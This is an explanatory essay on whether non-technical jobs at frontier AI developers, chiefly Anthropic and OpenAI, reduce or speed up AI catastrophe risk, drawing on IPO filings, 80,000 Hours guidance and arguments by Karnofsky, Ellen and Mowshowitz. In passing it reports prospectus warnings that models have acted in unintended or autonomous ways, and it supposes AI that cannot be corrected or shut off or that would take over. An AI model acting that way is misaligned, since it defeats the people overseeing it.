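# Business, legal and operations jobs at frontier AI developers as a way to reduce AI risk

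## What non-technical staff at AI developers do

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable. The usual examples are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. The group's membership changes. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put Meta among the leaders and named Mistral and xAI as contenders. Besides researchers and engineers, these companies employ many people in non-technical roles, such as lawyers, salespeople, accountants, recruiters and press officers. Some of them took the job to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Other people who worry about the same catastrophe think that most of these jobs bring it closer, because a richer company can build dangerous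 systems sooner.

The feared catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It might happen if developers build systems that are more capable than people and have goals nobody intended, and then cannot correct them or switch them off. It might also come from misuse, if a customer, or a thief who has copied the model, uses it for cyberattacks or to make a biological weapon.

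The companies themselves concede some of this. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company to investors. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors is that Anthropic's models have already behaved in unintended or autonomous ways and may do so again. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes another, that by using AI to speed up its own research, Anthropic may make its models more capable faster than it can make them safe. The extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Lawyers list nearly anything that could go wrong as a risk factor, so these warnings don't indicate how likely the events are.

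Developers have responded by publishing safety frameworks, policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they then require. The main ones are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### The jobs

Lawyers at a developer negotiate contracts, deal with regulators and lawsuits, and advise on what the company may release and on what terms. Much of the work concerns compute, the industry's word for computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. In January 2026 Anthropic was looking for a lawyer in San Francisco or New York to work only on compute. Anthropic's *Commercial Counsel, Compute & Infrastructure* describes a senior adviser to the company's compute and compute-finance teams who negotiates and manages the company's most financially significant deals.

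Sales and partnerships staff find customers and keep them. OpenAI's *Account Director, Commercial*, an advert on its careers site in August 2026, is for a New York salesperson who takes small and medium-sized businesses from first conversation to signed contract, then persuades them to buy more. A single large account can matter a great deal. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of more than $1.6 billion each.

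Recruiters and human resources staff decide whom the company approaches, and handle pay and working conditions. In OpenAI's *Recruiter, AI/ML Research*, from June 2026, the company wanted someone to sit inside the research organisation, learn its priorities and bring in leading and emerging AI researchers. (Openings like these close quickly, and any of the three may have gone.)

Finance staff plan spending and raise money. In the extreme case, Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its share sale, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The founders sold about 23.6 million of those shares and kept the proceeds, so the company raised about $92 billion before bankers' fees. It also held a private placement, a direct sale to chosen investors, which was planned to raise $26 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI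 giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

Communications staff explain the company to the public, and policy staff explain it to governments and argue for the rules it wants. Operations staff keep the company running, in jobs that range from managing payroll and offices to serving as a chief of staff who takes on some of an executive's work. 80,000 Hours, writing mainly about nonprofits that work on AI safety, interviewed one chief of staff who ran a hiring round and drafted the chief executive's public statements. The chief of staff thought this work was valuable because it let the chief executive spend the time on more urgent questions of strategy.

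### Three routes from a job to the risk

Safety-relevant work is any work that raises or lowers the chance of a large-scale catastrophe. A lawyer or a recruiter can do it by making a safety decision, supporting safety staff, or making the company as a whole stronger. A job is an indirect role if it affects the risk through what it enables the company or its safety staff to do, rather than through safety research of its own.

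Some decisions that look purely commercial also affect safety. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, a group that probably includes other AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers. On nine months' revenue of $33 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Someone has to decide how hard to look for such customers and whether to cut them off, which affects both the company's income and how fast its capabilities spread to developers with weaker safeguards. Few non-technical employees make decisions of that size alone, but many prepare them or can delay them.

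Support staff can help reduce risk by saving time for people who work on safety. If a safety researcher loses a day a week to contracts, hiring and arguments over access to computers, a colleague who takes over those tasks adds most of a day of safety research a week. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an operations job that improves coordination between a safety team and the rest of the company, and guesses that such jobs often help. Some adverts are plainly for jobs of this type. Anthropic's *Commercial Counsel, SPARC (Safety, Policy, and Research Contracts)* (2026), posted on an investment firm's jobs board in August, is for a lawyer whose contracts include those of the safety and policy teams.

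The word "safety" in a job title is only weak evidence that the job reduces AI risk, though. In June 2026 OpenAI was looking for a communications manager for its safety research, with at least seven years' experience. The duties included helping the company speak responsibly about what its models can do and what remains uncertain, and spotting risks to its reputation early. Going by the advert, someone in that post could leave the public better informed about AI risk, or could mostly protect the company from criticism.

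Most of these jobs usually strengthen the developer in a general way. A salesperson closes deals, an accountant keeps the books in order, and the company grows. People disagree most sharply about whether this is good, and three terms are useful for following the debate. Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which very powerful AI systems exist. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster because its rivals are moving fast. The race to the top is the hope that one developer's good safety practice pushes its rivals to match it.

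One job can affect AI risk in several ways at once. A research recruiter at OpenAI strengthens the company with every hire, but supports safety work only when the hire joins a safety team. A compute lawyer at Anthropic secures chips that colleagues will use both to train more capable models and to run safety experiments, and has little say over how much goes to each.

### From revenue to models

AI developers fund new models with what customers pay to use existing ones and with money from investors who hope for later profit. They spend this money on staff and compute. Some of the compute is used to answer customers' requests, and the rest goes to research experiments and training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. A better model attracts more customers and investors, so the company can afford a larger training run. For example, Anthropic's stated plan is to reinvest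 revenue in research, talent and computing infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

Anthropic's accounts are the easiest to read of any developer's because of the share sale. The figures to June come from Financial Express, and the third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

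| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $693 million |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $567 million |

(Headlines gave a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that is an accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic's own valuation went up.)

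Compute takes the largest share of spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for every dollar of revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). This covers serving customers as well as training. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but $5 billion of short-term compute led to a loss in the third, as Rijo reports. Spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose to $3.17 billion in the first half, from $120 million a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). Because that figure includes partnerships, the number of salespeople did not necessarily grow 26-fold.

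Anthropic's sales matter less for funding its next training run than for how much it can promise to pay later. The company had raised about $141 billion from investors by the end of June and still had $131 billion on hand, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a lack of cash was not holding back its next model. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. That is over $100 billion a year, while sales at the third-quarter pace bring in about $68 billion. Sales growth or investors' cash has to cover the difference, and both depend heavily on non-technical staff.

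The figures in the prospectus are the best available, since investors can sue over false statements in it. However, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy. Figures from different weeks also differ. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the first public version, of 26 October, left the table of commitments blank. Anthropic filled it in a week later with a total of $895.4 billion. In between, Mowshowitz had estimated roughly $800 billion.

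The evidence for OpenAI is much thinner. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays an October Reuters report in which an unnamed source said OpenAI was telling investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and was heading for $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI declined to comment. Annualised revenue scales up a recent short period to a full year, so it is not comparable with the sums Anthropic actually took in. Google DeepMind's parent group makes large profits from other businesses, so DeepMind's research budget probably depends less on sales of its own models.

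Headcounts are also rough. According to Mint, Anthropic reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over twelve months. Its revenue in that period was about $35 billion, which implies a little over 5,000 employees. The per-employee figure is an average, so it doesn't show how much one more accountant would add. OpenAI listed 827 openings in August 2026, including openings for account associates in Tokyo and Mandarin-speaking account associates in Singapore. 80,000 Hours estimates that both companies have grown their staff five- to tenfold since 2023.

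Safety research is paid for out of the same funds. A company with more money and compute can give its safety researchers more of both, but management decides their share. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty doesn't specify how much it must spend on safety. There seems to be no reliable public figure for any developer's total safety spending, so it is much harder to check whether more revenue leads to more safety work than whether it leads to more compute.

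### How the question arose

Career advisers began to discuss these jobs around 2023. 80,000 Hours published the first version of its guide that June, when Anthropic was on course for $41 million in annual revenue. The main debate then was whether researchers and engineers who feared an AI catastrophe should take jobs that make the models more capable. 80,000 Hours had asked 22 people it considered well informed. The 11 who answered disagreed, and it published their answers. The guide had little more than a sentence on business jobs, a guess that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising contribute to hype and acceleration. The 2024 revision extended the caution to human resources, sales and operations, with an exception for companies that the applicant has strong reasons to trust.

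The advisers brought some terms of their own. Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make a person's later work more effective, and a few years at a famous company can provide a lot of it. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. It depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work equally well. If the runner-up for a sales job would have closed the same deals, choosing one candidate over the other hardly affects the company's growth. A person's decision to take the job matters much more when the company cannot find a second good candidate, and it then also matters whether the company's growth is good.

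## The case that a careful developer's success makes AI safer

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe still want certain developers to grow. They expect very powerful AI to arrive whatever any single company does, and they would rather it came from careful people. If they are right, a salesperson at a careful developer makes the world safer by closing deals. The argument has five steps:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whether or not careful people take part.
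2. A developer at or near the frontier can reduce the risk in ways that nobody else can.
3. Staying near the frontier takes enormous sums, which have to come from customers or from investors who expect customers.
4. Winning and serving customers takes lawyers, salespeople, recruiters, accountants and operations staff.
5. So, at a developer that uses its position well, their work makes a catastrophe less likely.

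Anthropic has published versions of the first three of these steps, and Holden Karnofsky, who works there, has defended the first two at length. 80,000 Hours accepts the conclusion only if a company can keep building powerful AI while giving safety enough priority, a balance it compares to walking a tightrope. In that case, it thinks strengthening the company would be very helpful, even from a job with no safety duties.

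### Why Anthropic builds frontier models and sells them

Anthropic first explained its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), writing that it exists largely because safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety techniques work only on large models. One such technique is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to test how well their techniques work as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work with large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. Buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to look inside the model and retrain it.

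A developer can do safety research on a frontier model without selling it. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and prioritized safety research over a public release. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company acknowledged that safety-minded researchers might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that if they were too cautious, they would only study systems far behind the frontier.

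*Claude's Constitution*, a later document on how Anthropic wants its models to behave, describes the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. The document calls commercial success "central to our mission" because success allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Sales staff who help build a large customer base could therefore be useful even if the money paid for no extra research, since governments and rivals take notice of big companies.

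A place at the frontier has also become far more expensive. In April 2022 Anthropic had about 40 people and nothing on sale, and it raised $580 million to build infrastructure for studying more powerful models, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Four years later it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. A few sympathetic investors could cover the first sum but not the second. (This step is weaker for Google DeepMind, which has its parent's profits to draw on.)

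Anthropic made a similar case to investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* sums up the prospectus as a paradox in which the company must make AI more powerful to make it safer. The term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), though Anthropic adds that it cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

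OpenAI has defended its own speed on different grounds. In 80,000 Hours' summary, a company that develops AI quickly and releases it along the way lets society adapt in stages, instead of meeting an extremely powerful system all at once. A related worry is that if AI research slowed while the world's supply of compute kept growing, developers could later use the extra compute to make a sudden jump. 80,000 Hours thought that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had undermined this reasoning by pursuing large ventures in compute, which would make the later jump bigger. The argument doesn't depend on OpenAI being more careful than other developers, so if it holds, it supports sales jobs at any developer.

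### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. He joined Anthropic in early 2025 and advises the company on preparing for risks from advanced AI. Much of his work is on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He makes his case in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded with him in July 2025.

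He has conflicts of interest, as he said himself. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, which gives him a big financial stake in the company. He also contributed to Claude's constitution, so his agreement with it adds little evidence. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. But he held a similar view before he took the job. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he listed "a successful and careful AI lab" among four things humanity needed, alongside alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), safety standards and information security.

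Karnofsky puts most of his effort into the first step. He thinks the AI race is poorly described as a coordination problem, because too many developers don't believe in the risk or don't care about it. Critics of Anthropic often describe it that way, arguing that every developer would slow down if the others did, so each one that keeps racing makes things worse for all. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring. He concedes that progress would slow a little with fewer people working on it, but he expects only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome slower progress in itself, and thinks the world would probably pause AI development if everybody saw things his way. But he thinks it would do more harm than good if the worried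 people withdrew.

This is hard to check because it depends on what executives privately want. Wiblin suggested that some might be more frightened than they admit. Karnofsky replied that he would be very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

Events in 2026 fit his picture less well. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, chief executives called for slower development in the months after July while their companies kept releasing models. Those calls may have been empty talk, but developers would also behave this way if several of them wanted to slow down and none would go first. Anthropic's position seems to fit the second explanation. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will slow development only if the whole industry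 does. Karnofsky had already addressed this kind of situation. He agreed that companies which race only because of each other should be able to solve the problem, but thought that a couple of real holdouts would change what the rest ought to do.

A careful company also has to stay competitive while paying for safety work that its rivals skip. Wiblin and Karnofsky call this extra cost the "safety tax". Karnofsky thinks a company can cover it if the best people prefer to work somewhere responsible, because hiring them gives it an advantage over rivals, and it can give up part of that advantage to work on safety. It can also look for safety measures that take a lot of effort to develop but little to run. He compares these to solar power, which needed subsidised research before it could compete with coal.

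### What a developer can do from the frontier

Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours both give examples of the second step. These examples vary a lot in how much they depend on having the best models or the most customers.

The race to the top is the best known of these. In one version, a company develops a safety measure and makes it so cheap that rivals have little excuse not to adopt it. Karnofsky's example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to give forbidden help). Getting the filters to work took effort, and making them cheap enough for other companies took more. In the other version, a company gains recruits or customers because people see it as responsible, and rivals have to compete on responsibility, perhaps with measures of their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that businesses want models they can control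 and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If so, safety work helps sales, but a company that cared only about profit would do the same work, up to the point where customers stopped paying for it.

80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy influenced the safety frameworks OpenAI and Google DeepMind published within a year, though a rival can copy a policy and later weaken it.

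Karnofsky also offers a precedent from outside AI. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Once a few had agreed, others quickly followed, and Karnofsky thinks that perhaps half or more of the pledges held. He credits the success to the measure being cheap for the companies and a real help to the hens. The precedent is decent evidence that cheap standards spread under pressure. It is much weaker evidence that somebody has to run a competing company to spread them, because the campaigners didn't run a supermarket themselves. In AI, an insider mostly adds the ability to invent the measure and show that it works on a product people buy.

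Research on the newest models is a clearer reason for a developer to be at the frontier. 80,000 Hours points out that staff inside a developer have stronger models, more compute and better experimental tools than outsiders. But sales matter here only as a source of funds. Anthropic put research before release in 2022, which shows that a company can study a model without selling it, as long as someone else pays.

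Having customers directly helps a developer warn others about AI risks, because the more people use a model, the more the developer can observe. It sees how its models behave in tests and in ordinary use, and it can publish what it finds whether or not its rivals do the same. Karnofsky mentions Clio, an Anthropic system that tracks trends in how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that in the worst case, where nobody can make very capable AI safe, its job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could act to prevent dangerous AI from being built.

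A warning from a company that loses money by giving it should be more believable than one from a campaigner. Still, Karnofsky isn't sure that anyone would listen. If he ran a developer and had a model that might be both able and willing to take over, without clear evidence either way, whether he paused would depend on what the pause could achieve. It might persuade governments to regulate and rivals to stop, or people might laugh and carry on. He would ask his policy team which was more likely, so the company's biggest safety decision would rest partly on the judgement of non-technical staff.

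A successful developer can also influence law. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that nonprofits benefit from looking neutral, but that politicians often want to know how a rule will affect business and the economy, and a company can tell them. If a developer already follows a proposed rule and still makes money, that is good evidence that the rule is affordable. 80,000 Hours had the impression that AI companies were instrumental in the US executive order on safe AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. It also warned of a conflict of interest, because these companies were shaping rules for themselves and their competitors.

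A developer can also coordinate with rivals. It might share safety findings, or buy or merge with another project to prevent the release of a dangerous system. A small company with weak models has little to offer in such talks. Of the items on the list, this one depends most on the developer's size, and it would require a lot of work from lawyers and finance staff.

80,000 Hours adds defensive deployment, which means using early powerful systems to protect people before others have the same capabilities, and notes that people dispute whether this is possible. Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026 when, according to Financial Express, it initially restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for cybersecurity work because of its capabilities. Only a company that gets a capability early can give defenders a head start. Someone presumably also had to choose those organisations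 and draft their terms.

### Why staff take these jobs

Anthropic wants its business staff to see their work as part of its mission. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* calls the company's people, finance, legal and recruiting teams "the human engines that make Anthropic go". Its *Shape how AI meets the world* lists clarity, judgement and "a genuine interest in the mission" as qualities the company wants in non-technical applicants. Its advert for a compute lawyer describes the job as leading legal strategy for the technical foundation of frontier research. These are recruitment materials, so they are evidence of how Anthropic pitches the jobs, not of why people accept them.

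First-person accounts from lawyers, salespeople or accountants are hard to find. They may write less in public than researchers do, or few of them may have taken the job to reduce AI risk. The closest accounts come from people in other roles. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's character, and published his reasons along with his views on safety-focused people working at AI companies. He was speaking only for himself, but he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

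Karnofsky comes closest to an argument for operations work when he discusses how Anthropic is run. He said that some people who are very good at running a company wouldn't want to run one whose approach to safety they didn't feel good about, and acknowledged that he was talking about his wife. The same could hold for a finance director or a head of recruiting. If the mission attracts someone better than the company could otherwise hire, that person and the recruiter who found them help the company do more with its money, which lets it spend more on safety.

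He did not say that everyone worried about AI should join Anthropic. He joined partly because his marriage meant he could never offer a nonprofit the neutrality that nonprofits depend on, which is an unusual reason. He told listeners to look at many organisations and suggested leaning a little towards nonprofits, because companies have so many openings that they would otherwise dominate a search.

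### What has to be true

Someone can accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth. Growth reduces risk only if the company is more careful than those it displaces, stays careful under pressure, and does more good than the harm it causes by speeding up its rivals.

A careful developer's success displaces its competitors to some extent. 80,000 Hours notes that developers compete for limited compute, talent and investment, so one company's gain may be another's loss. It also suggests that an unusually responsible company might reduce the danger from less cautious newcomers by moving faster. If a salesperson signs a bank that was about to choose a less careful developer, the careful company gets money that its competitor would have received. If the bank was not going to buy any AI, the sale adds to the industry's income, and the benefit has to come from what the careful company does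 with the money.

Deciding which company is more careful takes judgement. Karnofsky advises against relying on any single promise or governance rule. He would list 20 or so things a company has done, compare them with what its competitors did, and bet on the overall picture. He is comfortable doing this partly because he knows Anthropic's founders extremely well. He thinks people without that advantage can use the public record, or can trust no AI company and do good safety work elsewhere. Someone who thinks no developer is careful enough can accept that frontier companies have special powers to reduce risk and still deny that any of them will use those powers well.

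Even a company that starts out careful may come under pressure to move faster. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak complains that it has no real discussion of incentives. He expects founders, funders and employees to face enormous incentives to accelerate, and he wanted the essay to explain how they would resist. Karnofsky accepts much of this. He called it "a very strong possibility" that competition would push Anthropic towards spending nearly everything on keeping up, and said of its present balance that "this may not last". According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has said that about 6% of the compute for its AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July 2026. The other 94% or so went to other work, though one week at one company can't show a trend.

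Staying competitive might even require recursive self-improvement, which is one of the largest risks on Anthropic's own list. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making it the core of the company's business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If that's right, the second and third steps conflict, because Anthropic could keep its power to reduce AI risk only by pursuing recursive self-improvement.

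Other critics dispute the first step, that powerful AI is coming regardless. They think governments could stop or slow the race, and that a company that treats powerful AI as inevitable helps to make it so. Karnofsky agrees that the risk can't get really low without government policy. He disagrees with these critics about how likely such policy is any time soon, and about whether a developer that stays in the race makes that policy more or less likely.

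Matuschak also objected that Anthropic's essay didn't explain how the company's actions would affect other developers. One effect is that a good part of what Anthropic's sales staff bring in will go to SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for compute. Hindustan Times puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which is expected in December 2026. That is around $37 billion a year, more than half of what Anthropic earns at its third-quarter pace. However, xAI can't train its own models on chips that Anthropic is using.

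## The case that commercial work speeds up a dangerous race

Other people who fear an AI catastrophe think closing deals makes such a catastrophe more likely, even at the most careful developer. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems that are more capable than people. Finding out may take years of research, and governments may need years more to agree on rules. If powerful AI arrives a year sooner, everyone has a year less for this work. Staff who promote products, attract investors or just help the company run well make it arrive sooner. 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at frontier developers have this effect, and that it may be the main effect of taking one. It calls this argument very powerful, but not always decisive.

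Opponents of commercial work disagree about how far to take the argument. Some would refuse any job that speeds up AI as long as nobody has a plan for making it safe. Others object mainly that one company's success pushes its rivals to move faster, or that employees known to care about safety make a dangerous company look respectable.

### From a sale to lost time

Although commercial staff work far from the research, they help pay for the larger training runs that probably speed it up most. 80,000 Hours has the impression that training larger models, on more compute and data, does the most to bring powerful AI closer. Adapting a finished model to particular uses, or building applications on it, has a smaller direct effect. A sales team therefore speeds up AI mainly by financing bigger training runs, while a fundraiser or a lawyer who works on compute deals does so more directly.

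*Anthropic: The 'responsible' AI company?* (The Week, 2026) quotes the writer Jasmine Sun's prediction that Anthropic will spend the money from its share sale on "more compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do". If she is right, the lawyers, accountants and press officers who worked on the sale helped to fund one of the dangers described in the prospectus.

Money raised now can also make it harder to slow down later. Anthropic can't cover its compute commitments from current sales, and customers pay more for better models. An executive who wanted to pause would have to explain to shareholders how the company would pay its bills.

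Even a careful developer can speed up the race. It adds its own safety work, but if it speeds up the whole field, safety researchers everywhere have less time. If 2,000 people around the world work on preventing an AI catastrophe, and one developer's growth brings powerful AI forward by a month, they lose about 167 person-years of work in total. At $1 million per person per year, replacing that work would cost $167 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. So if money can replace time, a careful developer could easily add more safety work than it takes away, provided that it spent the money on safety and could find the people.

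The acceleration argument is much stronger if money can't replace time. Some experiments have to be run in order because each depends on the result of the last. Legislatures and treaty negotiators also take years, however much anyone spends. Both points seem at least partly true, so the lost month probably costs more than $167 million, but nobody knows how much more.

A common reply is that a slowdown now would only lead to a sudden jump later, because compute would pile up in the meantime (a "hardware overhang"). If available compute doubled every year and all developers stopped training new models for three years, the first training run after the pause could be eight times as large as the last one before it. Without the pause, researchers would have had two or three generations of models to study that resembled the dangerous ones but weren't yet dangerous.

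Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the overhang effect was real. He guesses that it mattered more than all the additional direct work the AI safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier. According to Wiblin, Christiano would welcome an industry-wide slowdown but doubts that slowing one part of the industry a little achieves much.

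Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, answers that using more chips leads manufacturers to make more. Microsoft built extra data centres for OpenAI and bought more chips to fill them, and Nvidia expanded its chip production. Ellen adds that reckless companies can use the overhang argument as easily as careful ones.

The first of these answers especially weakens the case for commercial jobs. The overhang reply is strongest if the supply of chips grows at the same pace whatever AI companies earn. In that case, it may be safer to develop AI steadily with the chips that exist. But Anthropic alone has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, so AI companies' income is now a major reason anyone builds more of it. Even 80,000 Hours' version of the argument is about slowing down everything except hardware. It might support the work of a researcher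 who gets more out of existing chips, but it gives little support to that of a fundraiser or lawyer whose job is to secure new ones.

OpenAI argues for releasing models early because society adapts better in stages. Some preparation does have to wait for a working model. For example, a bank can't train its staff very well to spot AI-assisted fraud before it has seen any. This is a decent reason to sell a model that already exists, but a much weaker reason to use the income to train the next one sooner, because people then have less time to adapt at each stage.

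Wiblin raised a similar point with Mowshowitz, that alignment researchers seem to be making faster progress than they were five years ago, partly because they can now study models closer to the advanced AI they are concerned about. Mowshowitz replied that people can't say both that safety research must wait for better models and that it is already going well. Both could be true, since researchers might learn a lot from today's models and more from the next ones. But Mowshowitz also said he never hears anyone claim that alignment research has stalled. If it hasn't, researchers can still learn from the models they have, and they don't urgently need salespeople to bring in money for the next one.

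### Refusing all such work

80,000 Hours mentions people who think it is never acceptable to speed up AI without a plan for making it safe, and says they may also favour pausing AI development until the world has such a plan. Some would turn down even safety jobs. Silicon Forward's *Why Joe Rogero Says No to Frontier AI Labs* (2025), a secondhand and rather weak source, quotes Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. His answer to alignment researchers who ask whether to join a frontier developer is "always 'No.'"

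Ellen reached a similar conclusion earlier. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives four reasons why he thinks safety researchers do more harm than good at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic:

- Safety researchers can't keep up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.
- Work on safety is hard to separate from work on capabilities.
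- Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products.
- Research into dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them.

A famous example of the third reason is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published the technique in 2017, and Ellen argues that it made OpenAI's language models fit to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique has arguably sped up the whole field. It still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, but notes that people disagree sharply about which research does.

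If Ellen is right about safety researchers, the case for most of the support jobs around them also fails. A lawyer who gives a safety team an extra day a week helps only if the team's work does more good than harm. Ellen also complained about product and support jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote an earlier version of the guide, replied that even non-safety jobs can be the best step for some readers.

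Ellen's view depends heavily on his belief, which many safety researchers don't share, that no one will ever be able to keep a general, self-improving AI system safe. On that view, safety research can't justify any acceleration, and the only worthwhile use of time is to stop such systems from being built. Someone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable can agree with much of what he says about products and still want safety teams to have good support staff.

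Mowshowitz also disagrees with 80,000 Hours, but he doesn't go as far as Ellen. In 2024 he told Wiblin that its guidelines on these jobs were "very wrong". He thought someone worried about extinction could reasonably take a safety job, after checking that the company does real safety work that won't make its models more capable. He objected to people joining OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital or influence while building the thing they feared. He estimated that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people were directly advancing the frontier, and said a worried person could work anywhere else in the economy. Wiblin replied that 80,000 Hours actually considers the question complicated, because advisers it trusts disagree about it more than about almost anything else.

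Mowshowitz, who called himself a moderate, thought a job at Anthropic in particular was worth considering for someone who had personally investigated the company and would quit if asked to do something harmful. He also said that people may take a job they think is helpful. He objected to people who think the work is harmful but take the job anyway, expecting to do it more responsibly than someone else would.

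Mowshowitz aimed his strongest criticism at people who build the models, so we can't assume all of it applies to a payroll manager. But his basic reasoning extends to business staff. By that reasoning, an accountant can work at OpenAI if they think its growth is good for the world, but not if they think it is bad and hope to be a good influence on their colleagues. 80,000 Hours later moved somewhat in his direction when it extended its warning to more business jobs in August 2024.

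A strict rule has some practical advantages. Someone who follows it doesn't have to estimate how many days a sales contract speeds up AI development, which nobody can do, and has less opportunity to talk themselves into a well-paid job. The rule applies even if another applicant would do the work anyway. Its main weakness is that it treats all developers alike, so it gives none of them a reason to behave better in order to attract worried staff. It is also hard to say how far the rule extends, since chipmakers, cloud companies, investors and paying customers all speed up AI too.

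Holden Karnofsky replies that progress would hardly slow if everyone who shares his fears stayed away. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends the rule by its results. One answer is that refusing the work could be part of a wider campaign for a pause. Mowshowitz thought there was almost no chance of everyone pausing within six months, but he was glad that some people were calling for it. In a crisis, governments tend to use blunt plans that have already been proposed, so someone has to propose a pause beforehand. Turning down a sales job does very little towards that unless the person also does something else to help.

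### How one company's success pushes the others

The best evidence that one company's success spurs its rivals comes from OpenAI's early products. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger language model than earlier ones. The journalist Karen Hao has reported how other companies reacted. DeepMind gave more resources to language models. Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, wanted to combine several teams' computing power to train one giant model, but executives didn't agree. Meta's leaders weren't interested, and large Chinese companies treated GPT-3 as an addition to their existing research. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" and merged its two AI research groups, Meta committed fully to AI, and Chinese investors began to fund very large models.

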